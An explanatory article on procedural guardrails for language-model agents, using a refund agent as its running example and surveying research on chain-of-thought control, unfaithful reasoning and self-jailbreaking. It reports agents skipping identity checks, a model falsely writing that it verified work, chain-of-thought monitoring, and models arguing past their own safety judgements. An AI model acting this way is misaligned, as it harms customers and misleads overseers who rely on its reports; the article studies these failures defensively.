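# Procedural safety guardrails for language-model agents that write their own chain of thought

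## How an agent reasons its way through a procedure

A procedural guardrail is a rule about which steps an AI agent must take, in what order and under what conditions, such as "Verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund." These agents run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece (a token) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far. Such an agent usually decides what to do next by writing out its reasoning, then acts on it. It usually receives a company's refund procedure as more text to take into account, whereas a conventional program would execute the procedure line by line.

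Companies already give agents this kind of work. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* lists customer support among the most promising uses and mentions refunds. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds hardware procurement, patient diagnosis and travel booking, all jobs whose procedures are in manuals written for human staff.

### Reasoning as text

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before it answers or acts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that writing one can substantially improve a model's answers. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt's sample problem, about tennis balls, showed only the final answer. When the sample included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3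 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. With eight such worked examples in its prompt, Google's PaLM 540B achieved the best result at the time on a standard set of math word problems.

Two control experiments suggest that the written steps help the model reach the answer. The gain disappeared when the model produced a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. The model's earlier text becomes input to its later text. Wei and colleagues left open whether the text captures everything the model computes on its way to an answer.

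In 2022, researchers got models to write a chain of thought by including worked examples in the prompt, or just a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, which learned this way to break down hard steps, correct its mistakes and switch approach when stuck. On a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

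The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored every attempt on two things: whether the final answer was right, and whether the reasoning sat between the required markers. Each attempt *i* then received an "advantage", its reward measured against the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

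Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts earn 1 and the other 12 earn 0, ignoring the format score. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a credit of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. The credit applies to the whole attempt, so an attempt that skips a check but gets the right answer earns as much as one that reaches it carefully.

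DeepSeek did not constrain how R1-Zero reasoned. During training, the model's score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with frequent re-checking and second attempts. They also mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started from several thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language. Even this mild constraint on the reasoning text slightly lowered performance.

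This kind of reasoning is *self-generated*, or self-induced, meaning that the model chooses the steps and their order as well as carrying them out. A clerk working through a numbered form only carries out the steps. The model can also choose whether to reason at all. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, current Claude models decide for each request whether to think first, the developer's "effort" setting is soft guidance, and developers should not build software that depends on every turn starting with reasoning.

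### From reasoning to tool calls

To issue a refund or take any other action, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, which outside software carries out. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) combined reasoning and tool calls in a loop of thought, action and observation that later agents adopted.

At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ, the record of everything so far, and picks an action from the set *A* that its environment offers. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. An action from *L* is a thought, which lengthens the context to *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought) but changes nothing outside the model. An action from *A* acts on the environment and returns an observation. Thoughts have no fixed form, and in tasks with many actions Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to have one. With one or two examples in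 the prompt, ReAct beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on a text-based game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site.

Why ReAct prompting worked is in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT models did better on the game when the examples held an ordinary chain of thought instead of one interleaved with actions, and that weak or even irrelevant guidance in the examples did no harm. Those results came from prompted models of an earlier generation, but the loop of reasoning, acting and observing is still in use. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, ordinary code that builds the prompts, runs the tools and keeps the loop going.

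Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example in which Claude, rather than a programmer, decides the order of the tool calls. A user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Claude returns a block of thinking and a call to a calculator. The developer's code runs the calculator and sends back 7,500. Claude thinks again and calls a database, which returns 5,200. Claude then thinks once more and answers that revenue is 44% above average.

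Programmers call that ordering control flow. It covers which step comes next, which branch to take, what to repeat and when to stop. In an agent, according to *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024), the model picks one action after another until it decides to stop. Anthropic's guide reserves the word "agent" for systems like this and uses "workflow" for those where code fixes the path in advance. The distinction shows up when a developer tries to force Claude to make a particular tool call next. If thinking is on, the newest Claude models return an error, while with some older ones the call goes through but the model skips its thinking. No single response combines the model's own reasoning with a next call that the developer has dictated.

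### A refund agent

Take an online shop whose agent handles refunds. The shop's procedure has six steps, in this order:

1. Verify the customer's identity.
2. Look up the order.
3. Check that the order is eligible for a refund.
4. If the amount is above $200, obtain approval from a human.
5. Issue the refund.
6. Log the refund.

Each step has its own tool. A customer asks for the money back on a $240 coat, and the agent produces this execution trace, the ordered record of its tool calls and their results:

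```
1. verify_identity(customer="C-481", code="7730")  -> verified
2. lookup_order(order="A-1097")                    -> coat, $240, delivered
3. check_eligibility(order="A-1097")               -> eligible
4. request_approval(order="A-1097", amount=240)    -> approved
5. issue_refund(order="A-1097", amount=240)        -> refunded
6. log_refund(order="A-1097", amount=240)          -> logged
```

On another run of the same request, the agent does this:

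```
1. lookup_order(order="A-1097")                    -> coat, $240, delivered
2. check_eligibility(order="A-1097")               -> eligible
3. request_approval(order="A-1097", amount=240)    -> approved
4. issue_refund(order="A-1097", amount=240)        -> refunded
5. log_refund(order="A-1097", amount=240)          -> logged
```

An agent that skips the identity check produces the same refund, log entry and polite message to the customer as one that performs it. Its chain of thought before the first call might read: "The customer knows the order number and the delivery address, so this is the account holder. I'll look up the order." This reasoning sounds sensible, but anyone holding the parcel's packing slip would know both details. The supervisor in step 3 approved an amount and had no reason to suspect that nobody had checked the customer's identity.

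Real agents do write like this. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of a support agent that compared a customer's details with the database. The email and billing address matched, the database had no phone number, and the agent concluded that two matches were enough under the policy. The agent may well have been right, but it made the comparison in its reasoning text, so a record of tool calls would not contain it. The shop's procedure avoids that problem by making verification a separate tool call.

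The second trace is hard to catch from its result. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with nearly the same procedure and deliberately let its refund tool pay out on orders whose eligibility nobody had checked, as a real payment system would. Mohammadi then planted single faults in correct runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply exactly the same. A language model that judged only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. With the full trace and an instruction to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Planted faults are tidier than an agent's own mistakes, so the perfect score probably overstates the method's accuracy. The reply-only judge, however, failed because the replies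 contained no evidence of the faults. *Compliance*, the degree to which an execution trace obeys the procedure, therefore needs to be measured separately from whether the final result is right.

### Rules about steps

In most writing on language models, "guardrail" means a content filter. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) surveys systems that inspect a model's inputs and outputs and block or alter whatever looks harmful. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a model that sorts messages into categories of unsafe content. Such a filter would pass both refund traces because neither contains an objectionable word.

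*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, classes a violation as procedural when the user has authorised the action and the system can perform it, but the agent skips a check or confirmation, or reverses the order of steps. If the user never authorised the action, the failure falls into another category. Not every rule in a company's manual is procedural. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, a rule that requires a person or a model to judge what counts as asking.

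Procedural rules come in two forms, and the difference matters a lot in practice. Most of the shop's rules are prohibitions: never refund before verifying identity, never refund an ineligible order, and never refund more than $200 without approval. An agent breaks a prohibition by making a specific tool call, so software can prevent the violation by blocking that call. The logging rule is an *obligation*. After issuing a refund, the agent must log it before the task ends. No single tool call breaks this rule. The agent breaks it by ending the task without logging the refund, and can still comply at any point before then.

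An agent that does nothing obeys every "never" rule but breaks any rule that requires an action. Anand and colleagues saw a travel-booking agent break both kinds of rule. It often tried to book business class after making up an urgent reason, and at other times it never booked anything. The researchers use the term *open duty* for an obligation that is in force but still unmet. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order in time, can express both prohibitions and obligations.

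### Where a rule can attach

The shop can put its identity rule in the prompt, in the model's training, in the reasoning text, at the tool call or in the control flow.

The easiest place to put a procedural rule is the prompt. A shop can write "always verify identity first" into the agent's instructions, and the model processes that sentence with the rest of its context. But *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that every control decision in such an agent is still sampled from the model's probabilities, so the instruction cannot guarantee compliance, and tests show that agents often break such rules.

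Training builds the rule into the model, by rewarding runs that verify first or by teaching the model to reason about the rule. OpenAI taught o1 to reason about its safety policies and reported that this made the model harder to talk out of them. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could not train policy compliance onto the raw chain of thought because it wanted to read that text for signs of manipulation. That seems hard to reconcile with teaching the model to reason about the policies. Training also only makes compliance more likely, and a shop that renames a step or moves the limit to $150 may have to train the model again.

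Software can also intervene in the reasoning text while the model is writing it, for instance by inserting a reminder or ruling out certain continuations. This can influence the decision before the agent acts on it. It works only if the model writes a chain of thought and the shop has access to it. OpenAI, for example, chose to show users of o1 only a summary.

A *gate* outside the model checks each proposed tool call and either lets it run or blocks it. When the agent in the second trace proposes `issue_refund`, the gate blocks the call because the record contains no successful `verify_identity`, regardless of the model's written justification.

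In the last option, a program rather than the model controls the order of steps. The program, often a workflow graph with fixed steps and permitted transitions, calls `verify_identity` itself and uses the model only for work inside a step, such as reading the customer's message. Sypherd and Belle recommend using ordinary code in this way for steps that must always happen, but warn that doing so too much reduces the autonomy that made the agent useful.

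*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt by the chip company Nvidia to put programmable rules around a model, distinguishes rules embedded in a model by training from "programmable rails" that a developer writes separately and can use with different models. The toolkit sits between the user and the model, and the developer writes dialogue flows for it in a small language called Colang. For each incoming message, the toolkit first has the model restate the message as a short standard phrase, such as "ask for refund". It then looks for a flow that matches the phrase and takes the next step from it, which can include running code such as an identity check. Finally, the model writes a reply that fits that step.

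When a refund request matches a flow, the steps run in the order the developer set. But the match depends on the model's paraphrase of the request, and where no flow fits, the model makes up the next step, using existing ones as a pattern. Much of the testing was on content filtering. With filters on both input and output, GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked close to 99% of harmful requests, up from 93% without them, and turned away 2% of harmless ones. Rebedea and colleagues advised against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety, and recommended that developers combine it with rules trained into the model.

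## Why rules about the model's own reasoning do not bind

The easiest way to impose the refund procedure is to describe it in the prompt and tell the agent to reason through it step by step, starting with who the customer is. The agent's reasoning will often follow that outline. But a rule binds only if the agent cannot break it, or at least if software can reliably detect when it does. An instruction about reasoning meets neither condition, partly because the reasoning is free text and partly because of how developers train reasoning models.

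### What the text can show

The rule "never refund before verifying identity" involves two events, a refund and a verification, and both are easy to find in an execution trace. A few lines of code can check whether a `verify_identity` call with the result "verified" comes before `issue_refund`. The developer wrote the list of tools, so the possible events are few and known in advance.

Reasoning steps don't come from a fixed list. "This is the account holder", "identity looks fine" and "she knows the delivery address, so I needn't ask" could each be a verification, a guess or a decision to skip the check. To apply a rule about verification, someone has to read the passage and judge which it is. If another language model does this, it will sometimes be wrong.

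Even the order of events can be hard to recover from prose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes tests in which a second model reads the record of an agent's work and answers a question about what the agent did. In a test about asking users for confirmation, the second model misjudged two cases with long chains of thought, on points such as whether an approval came before the code ran. Two cases are very few, but a procedural guardrail depends on whether steps like these happened in the right order.

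A model can also write that it performed a step when it didn't. OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that the model edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it had done neither. The script assigned the value that the calculation should have produced. The false statement was in a document rather than a chain of thought, but a model can write "verified" in either place without calling a tool.

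Models also do part of their work in the computation behind each token, without writing it down. When OpenAI prevented GPT-6 Astra from writing any reasoning, the model could still do many more tasks than its predecessors, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Even when allowed to write reasoning, it produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a rule required the reasoning to mention the identity check, an agent that made the check without mentioning it would therefore fail, and one that mentioned the check without making it would pass.

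### Whether the reasoning caused the action

Even when the written reasoning mentions the check and the agent makes it, the reasoning may not be why the agent made it. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* when it reflects what led the model to its answer. They can test this by changing one thing in the prompt, measuring whether the answers shift, and looking for any sign of the change in the reasoning.

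OpenAI ran a test of this kind on health questions, adding the patient's own opinion about the diagnosis. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought offered a rationale that looked independent of the opinion, even when the reasoning was long. According to the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.5 often mentioned the patient's diagnosis and then presented its own conclusion as if it came from the clinical evidence alone, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often acknowledged the connection between the patient's diagnosis and its own. Astra's final answers, however, credited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) argues that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory.

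*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example of a model's answer departing from its reasoning. Asked to name a fashion company, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed five candidates in its reasoning and argued for "Cipher", which had a double meaning and sounded modern. Its answer then proposed "Thread". The choice was inconsequential, and the paper uses the example to illustrate a different point. But if the conclusion had been "verify identity first", a rule that made the model include it in its reasoning would not have changed what the model did. Some models even override a safety judgement they have just written.

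The reasoning is still useful as evidence. In OpenAI's tests, monitoring models given the chain of thought generally did much better than those given only actions and outputs. A shop that reads its agent's reasoning may well discover that the agent accepts packing-slip details as proof of identity, and can then fix the procedure. But the shop cannot assume that controlling what the agent writes in its reasoning would determine whether it issues the refund.

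### A prompt changes the odds

A language model assigns a probability to a whole piece of text, *y*, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the context *c* and on the tokens before it:

*p*(*y* | *c*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *c*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Writing a rule *r* into the prompt replaces *c* with (*c*, *r*). Every factor may change, and some can change enormously if the instruction is good. But the softmax, which turns the model's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so the rule can make a forbidden continuation rare but cannot remove it. Developers often set the sampler to ignore very unlikely tokens, or always to take the most likely one, but those settings select tokens by probability, not by whether they follow the refund procedure. If the model's most likely next step is to skip the check,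 a sampler that always takes the most likely token will skip it every time.

An agent that obeys an instruction 99.9% of the time breaks it about ten times in 10,000 refunds. No one would mind if the rule were to greet customers politely, but if it were meant to prevent payments to people who may not be the account holder, the shop would probably want a firmer safeguard than an instruction in a prompt.

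### Instructions about how to reason

Until recently, instructing a model how to write its chain of thought did not make it much more likely to write it that way. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 items. Each item paired a question in mathematics, science or common-sense reasoning with one instruction about the reasoning: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), write only in capitals, or use no commas. A program could check each instruction, so the score was the share of reasoning traces that complied.

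The researchers also ran the same questions with the models instructed to set out their reasoning in the visible answer and follow the rule there. Compliance averaged 57.3% in the answer and 15.6% in the chain of thought. So the models could often write reasoning in the requested form, but did so much less often in the chain of thought, where they normally reason. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the best of the six at following the rules in its answers, complied 78.7% of the time there and 25.0% in its chain of thought.

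Compliance varied widely between instructions, which the averages do not show. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, and every model scored above 27% on that instruction. All six models scored zero in the chain of thought on the JSON and capitals instructions. Some of the successes on other instructions were luck. Kwon and colleagues based the word limit on the shortest fifth of the traces that GPT-OSS-120B wrote without a limit, so that model would pass about one time in five even if it ignored the instruction.

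The zero for JSON is a problem for anyone who hopes to check reasoning by program. Kwon and colleagues are right that structured reasoning would let software examine a trace for logic and compliance, but the model writes every field in that trace, including one that reads `identity_verified: true`, so the proof that the check took place is the tool call.

Compliance was also lower on harder sets of questions. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance averaged 0.784, but this is weak evidence because it rests on only five question sets per model. For some models, the length of the reasoning explained much of the correlation. Qwen3's correlation dropped from 0.863 to 0.335 once the researchers controlled for length.

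Telling the model exactly which part of its output counted as reasoning made no significant difference to compliance on the three models where the researchers tried it. Training helped somewhat. The researchers rewrote samples of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning to obey the instructions, then trained the model on 238 of them. Compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Compliance with the instruction to reason in capitals rose from zero to 0.35, but compliance with the JSON instruction reached only 0.09. Training on another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 0.44 but lowered accuracy to 0.68, which the researchers attributed to overfitting.

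Kwon and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends much more on whether the answer is right than on the reasoning before it. The way DeepSeek trained R1-Zero fits this explanation.

It is debatable how much of this applies to a refund agent. Writing in capital letters does not help a model solve a mathematics problem, but looking up an order does help an agent complete a refund, so an agent may follow a sensible procedure quite reliably even if it fails every formatting test. *ReasonIF* does not report how often agents skip steps. It shows only that a model may ignore an instruction while reasoning, even when the instruction is clear, simple and easy to check.

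### A larger test, and a different view of the result

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a much larger test of the same ability. Its benchmark, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks. Each task takes a problem from an established benchmark and adds one instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. Two of the five source benchmarks involve calling tools and fixing software, which brings the test closer to what agents do.

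*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their own reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions such as avoiding a particular word 5% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding does not explain the failures.

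Larger models complied somewhat better, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both made compliance worse. Over one reinforcement learning run on mathematics, the compliance score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten. These trends are a problem for anyone writing rules for reasoning, because much of the models' capability comes from reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

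OpenAI nevertheless regards this weakness as good news. The company reads chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, and a model that cannot reshape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it. Kwon and colleagues see much the same result as a defect that makes models harder to steer and audit. OpenAI has also committed itself not to train directly on the chains of thought of its frontier models, so it is unlikely to teach those models to follow rules in their reasoning.

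The ability has improved anyway. OpenAI now reports CoT-Control scores in its system cards, grouped by the length of the reasoning:

| Model | Traces of 750–1,250 tokens | Traces of about 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | – |

The middle column comes from the Astra card and covers only question-answering tasks. The right-hand column comes from the GPT-5.6 card and covers all five source benchmarks but excludes one type of instruction.

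One physics question came with an instruction to alternate capital and small letters throughout the reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether and how to follow the instruction, but did not follow it. Astra wrote the whole calculation in alternating letters from the first word. Astra's score rose during reinforcement learning, the reverse of the earlier pattern, and OpenAI is still investigating why. This is not limited to one company. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 averaged 50.0% on eight instructions of this type.

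Low compliance was therefore specific to particular models, and later models may well follow such instructions nearly always, although Astra still follows them only 60.9% of the time. Even a perfect score would mean only that the reasoning looked the way the developer had asked.

### Rules about the answer

The shop might stop writing rules for the reasoning and write them for the final reply instead: state the amount, stay under 100 words, promise nothing about future orders. Li and colleagues found that reasoning often makes models worse at following such rules, even though it lets them go over the rules before writing.

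The IFEval benchmark has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a word to mention three times. A second benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions whose parts depend on one another, so a model that fails one part automatically fails the parts that depend on it. Each model answered once directly and once after a prompt to reason step by step, and only the final answer was scored. With reasoning, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. The IFEval score of Meta's Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%.

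The loss was small for the strongest models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval, and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2% to 84.3%. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect in 2025 is a poor guide to how much a current model would lose, if anything.

Li and colleagues also read all IFEval samples and over 1,000 from ComplexBench to see what had gone wrong. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with odd requirements like using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a word limit, or when it added something well-meant that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in a reply meant to be entirely in another language. A refund agent could easily make the second mistake by reassuring a customer about something the shop never promised.

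To find out why, the researchers measured attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Let *C* be the tokens in the prompt that state the constraints, and let *a*ⱼ be the attention that token *j* receives at a given layer and step, averaged over the model's attention heads. The "constraint attention" at that layer and step is

α = (1 / |*C*|) × Σ *a*ⱼ, summed over the tokens *j* in *C*.

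They averaged α over the answer's tokens in the direct run and in the run with reasoning, then subtracted the second average from the first. The difference was positive in most cases, so the answer drew less on the constraints when reasoning came before it. The difference was larger, on average, when reasoning had made compliance worse.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, because attention weights add up to one and reasoning adds hundreds of tokens to the context. If a model spread its attention evenly, each token would get 0.5% in a context of 200 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 1,000. But dilution alone doesn't obviously explain why the drop was larger in the bad cases, and Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and compliance. The layer-by-layer comparison they show, which comes from a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, makes distraction a plausible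 cause but doesn't establish it.

Findings on the effect of length conflict. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Li and colleagues found that training for long reasoning often made models worse at following instructions on mathematical tasks, especially as their output grew. The findings may differ because the tasks did. A rule about the chain of thought itself is a simpler case, because each additional sentence is another chance to break it.

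### Whether small errors add up

The same thought underlies a common argument against letting a model run a long procedure by itself. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* of them right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, 20 steps give

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so one run in three contains a mistake. The shop's six steps would come out at 89%. To get 99% of 20-step runs right, the agent would need to be 99.95% reliable at each step.

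People often use this calculation to argue for moving the order of steps into code. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that all steps are equally risky, that errors are independent and that every error is final.

Steps are rarely equally risky. If nineteen steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 70% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 69% of the time. Fixing the one bad step raises that to about 98%, while perfecting the other nineteen raises it only to 70%.

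The assumption that steps fail independently matters even more. If each of 20 steps fails in 2% of runs, the share of faultless runs can range from 60%, if no run has more than one failure, to 98%, if all the failures fall in the same 2% of runs. Suppose that nine requests in ten are routine and the agent never errs on them, while on the tenth it errs at each step with probability 20%. The average success rate per step is still 98%, but the share of faultless runs is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8²⁰, or about 90%, compared with 67% if steps failed independently.

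The CoT-Control scores suggest that failures cluster. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 16.1% of traces of about 1,000 tokens. If each 1,000 tokens carried the same independent risk of failure, compliance at 5,000 tokens would be 0.161⁵, or about 0.01%. OpenAI measured 1.3%, over a hundred times as much. The comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different sets of tasks, but it agrees with Van Deventer and colleagues' finding that much of the failure occurs at the very start of the trace.

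When errors bunch together, the shop has fewer bad runs, but each bad run may contain several errors with a common cause. An agent that decides early on that the customer is genuine will probably interpret every later sign of trouble on that assumption.

Some errors are also recoverable. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, reliability per step rises from 98% to 99%, and the chance of completing 20 steps without an unrepaired error is 82%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 96%. Kwon and colleagues tried something similar by telling models that their reasoning had broken the instruction and letting them try again. Compliance rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points but stayed below 45% for every model. Part of the gain came from shorter reasoning on the second attempt, which made the word limit easier to meet.

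Self-review without outside feedback gives mixed results. When Li and colleagues had models review their own answers, 11 of 14 improved on IFEval, but 10 of 14 got worse on the more intricate ComplexBench. In CoT-Control, models that noticed their own violations mostly continued anyway.

A tool-using agent usually gets its feedback from the tools. If it mistypes an order number, the tool returns an error and the agent tries again. But if it skips an identity check, it gets no error, and a refund tool like the one in Mohammadi's simulated support desk still issues the refund. Agents therefore most easily repair errors that get in the way of finishing the task, and skipping a safety check rarely does.

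An agent also cannot make up for every skipped step later. It can still log a refund late, but once it has paid a stranger $240, verifying the customer's identity will not undo the violation.

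## Reasoning that overrides its own safety judgement, and training against it

A reasoning model can write in its chain of thought that a request is harmful, keep reasoning, and then help anyway. An agent handling refunds could fail the same way if it notes that nobody has verified the customer and then finds a reason to issue the refund. Researchers have mostly studied this failure with harmful requests, and most of the training against it teaches models to refuse them.

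### From recognising a risk to going ahead

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get a model past its safety training. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025, revised for publication in 2026), Mao, Zhang and colleagues use "Self-Jailbreak" for cases where the model's own reasoning has that effect. They gave reasoning models 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a dataset for testing models' defences, and divided each chain of thought into three stages. The model first identifies whether the request could be harmful (*risk awareness*), then weighs the danger and the user's likely intent (*risk analysis*), and finally decides whether to answer or refuse (*response strategy*). One language model judged whether the final answer was harmful, and another judged whether the model had identified the risk at the start.

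In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, and 93.7% of those for DeepSeek-R1, the model had recognised the harm before giving a harmful answer. Two human experts who checked a sample largely agreed with the automated judgements.

Mao and colleagues then read the traces and sorted the overrides into three types. Across five models, 57% to 59% were *warnings*, in which the model still considered the request dangerous but decided a disclaimer would make an answer acceptable. In 37% to 41%, called *benign reframing*, the model reinterpreted the request as innocent, for instance as educational. The other 2% to 5% were *logical fallacies*, in which complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt led the model to a wrong conclusion.

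In the shop, an agent that accepts packing-slip details as proof of identity is reframing, and one that pays an unverified customer and writes "identity not confirmed" in the log is relying on a warning. In more than half of the overrides, the model assessed the risk correctly and kept to that assessment but chose the wrong response, so making it better at spotting risks would not have helped.

Reasoning accounts for only part of the problem, because Qwen3 models still gave harmful answers to about a third of harmful requests when Mao and colleagues switched their thinking off. For the 32B model, the rate fell from 41.5% with thinking on to 30.9% with it off. The drop was smaller for the 8B model (41.4% to 35.4%) and the 14B model (35.6% to 32.3%).

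### A side effect of harmless training

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found the same behaviour in models trained to reason on ordinary mathematics, science or code. On 313 plainly harmful requests with no trick in the wording, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning-trained versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. Between 20% and 60% of those harmful answers followed reasoning in which the model justified bypassing its safety training, for example by supposing that the user was a security professional. That share is well below the one Mao and colleagues report, probably because they counted every harmful answer that followed a recognition of harm, whether or not the model had argued the harm away.

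The models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, they labelled 95% to 99% unsafe. The models also had not copied their justifications from the training data. One of them, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found no typical phrases such as "maybe the user" in those examples.

Their explanation is that reasoning training makes a model more compliant in general, and that the override sentences then make the request register as less harmful inside the model. To test this they used the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Comparing activations when a model complies with those when it refuses gives a "compliance" direction, and a similar comparison gives a direction for perceived harmfulness. The score at layer *l* is

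*s*ₗ = (*h*ₗ · *v*ₗ) / ‖*V*‖,

where *h*ₗ is the activation, *v*ₗ is the direction at that layer, and *V* joins the directions of all layers into one vector.

Yong and Bach took 102 traces with overrides, stopped each one at an override sentence, and had the model rewrite that sentence until it was no longer an override, keeping everything before it the same. The original sentences raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacements changed the scores by only −0.2 and +0.1. When the researchers pushed the activations back towards perceived harmfulness just after an override, the model refused more often. Most of this analysis used one model with 7 billion parameters.

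A company could cause a similar problem through its choice of reward. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for choices that conflicted with principles written in the prompt. All the models learned to disregard the principles, and they rationalised increasingly as training went on. If a shop rewarded its agent for every refund request it closed, even when it hadn't verified the customer, the agent might learn to disregard the identity rule and rationalise doing so.

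### Whether the written argument decides anything

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that whether a model refuses or complies is usually settled well before its chain of thought appears to switch from one to the other. They trained a simple classifier on four models' activations at the first token of the chain of thought. It predicted with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% whether the model would eventually refuse, where guessing would give 50%. They also cut chains of thought after the first 20% and had the model answer eight times from that point. The eight answers nearly always agreed. About 74% of the text's swings between refusing and complying came after the outcome was almost fixed.

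This only partly conflicts with Yong and Bach, who measured the effect of an override sentence on the model's internal scores, not how often it changed the final answer. Ri and colleagues also found that thinking changed the usual outcome for between 3% and 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. For three of the four models, these changes were mostly towards complying, which agrees with the results for Qwen3 with thinking on and off. Most overrides therefore probably rationalise an outcome that was already likely, and a minority change the outcome. If so, much of the behaviour may remain after a developer trains the model to stop writing these rationalisations.

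### Teaching a model the rules

Training models to reason about safety began before either study of self-jailbreaking. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught its o-series models the text of its safety policies. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, gave it prompts along with the relevant policy, and collected chains of thought that referred to that policy. A second model, also given the policies, filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then deleted the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuned on what remained, so that the model learned to recall the policy by itself. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward answers that the second model judged to comply with the policies. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and also refused fewer harmless requests.

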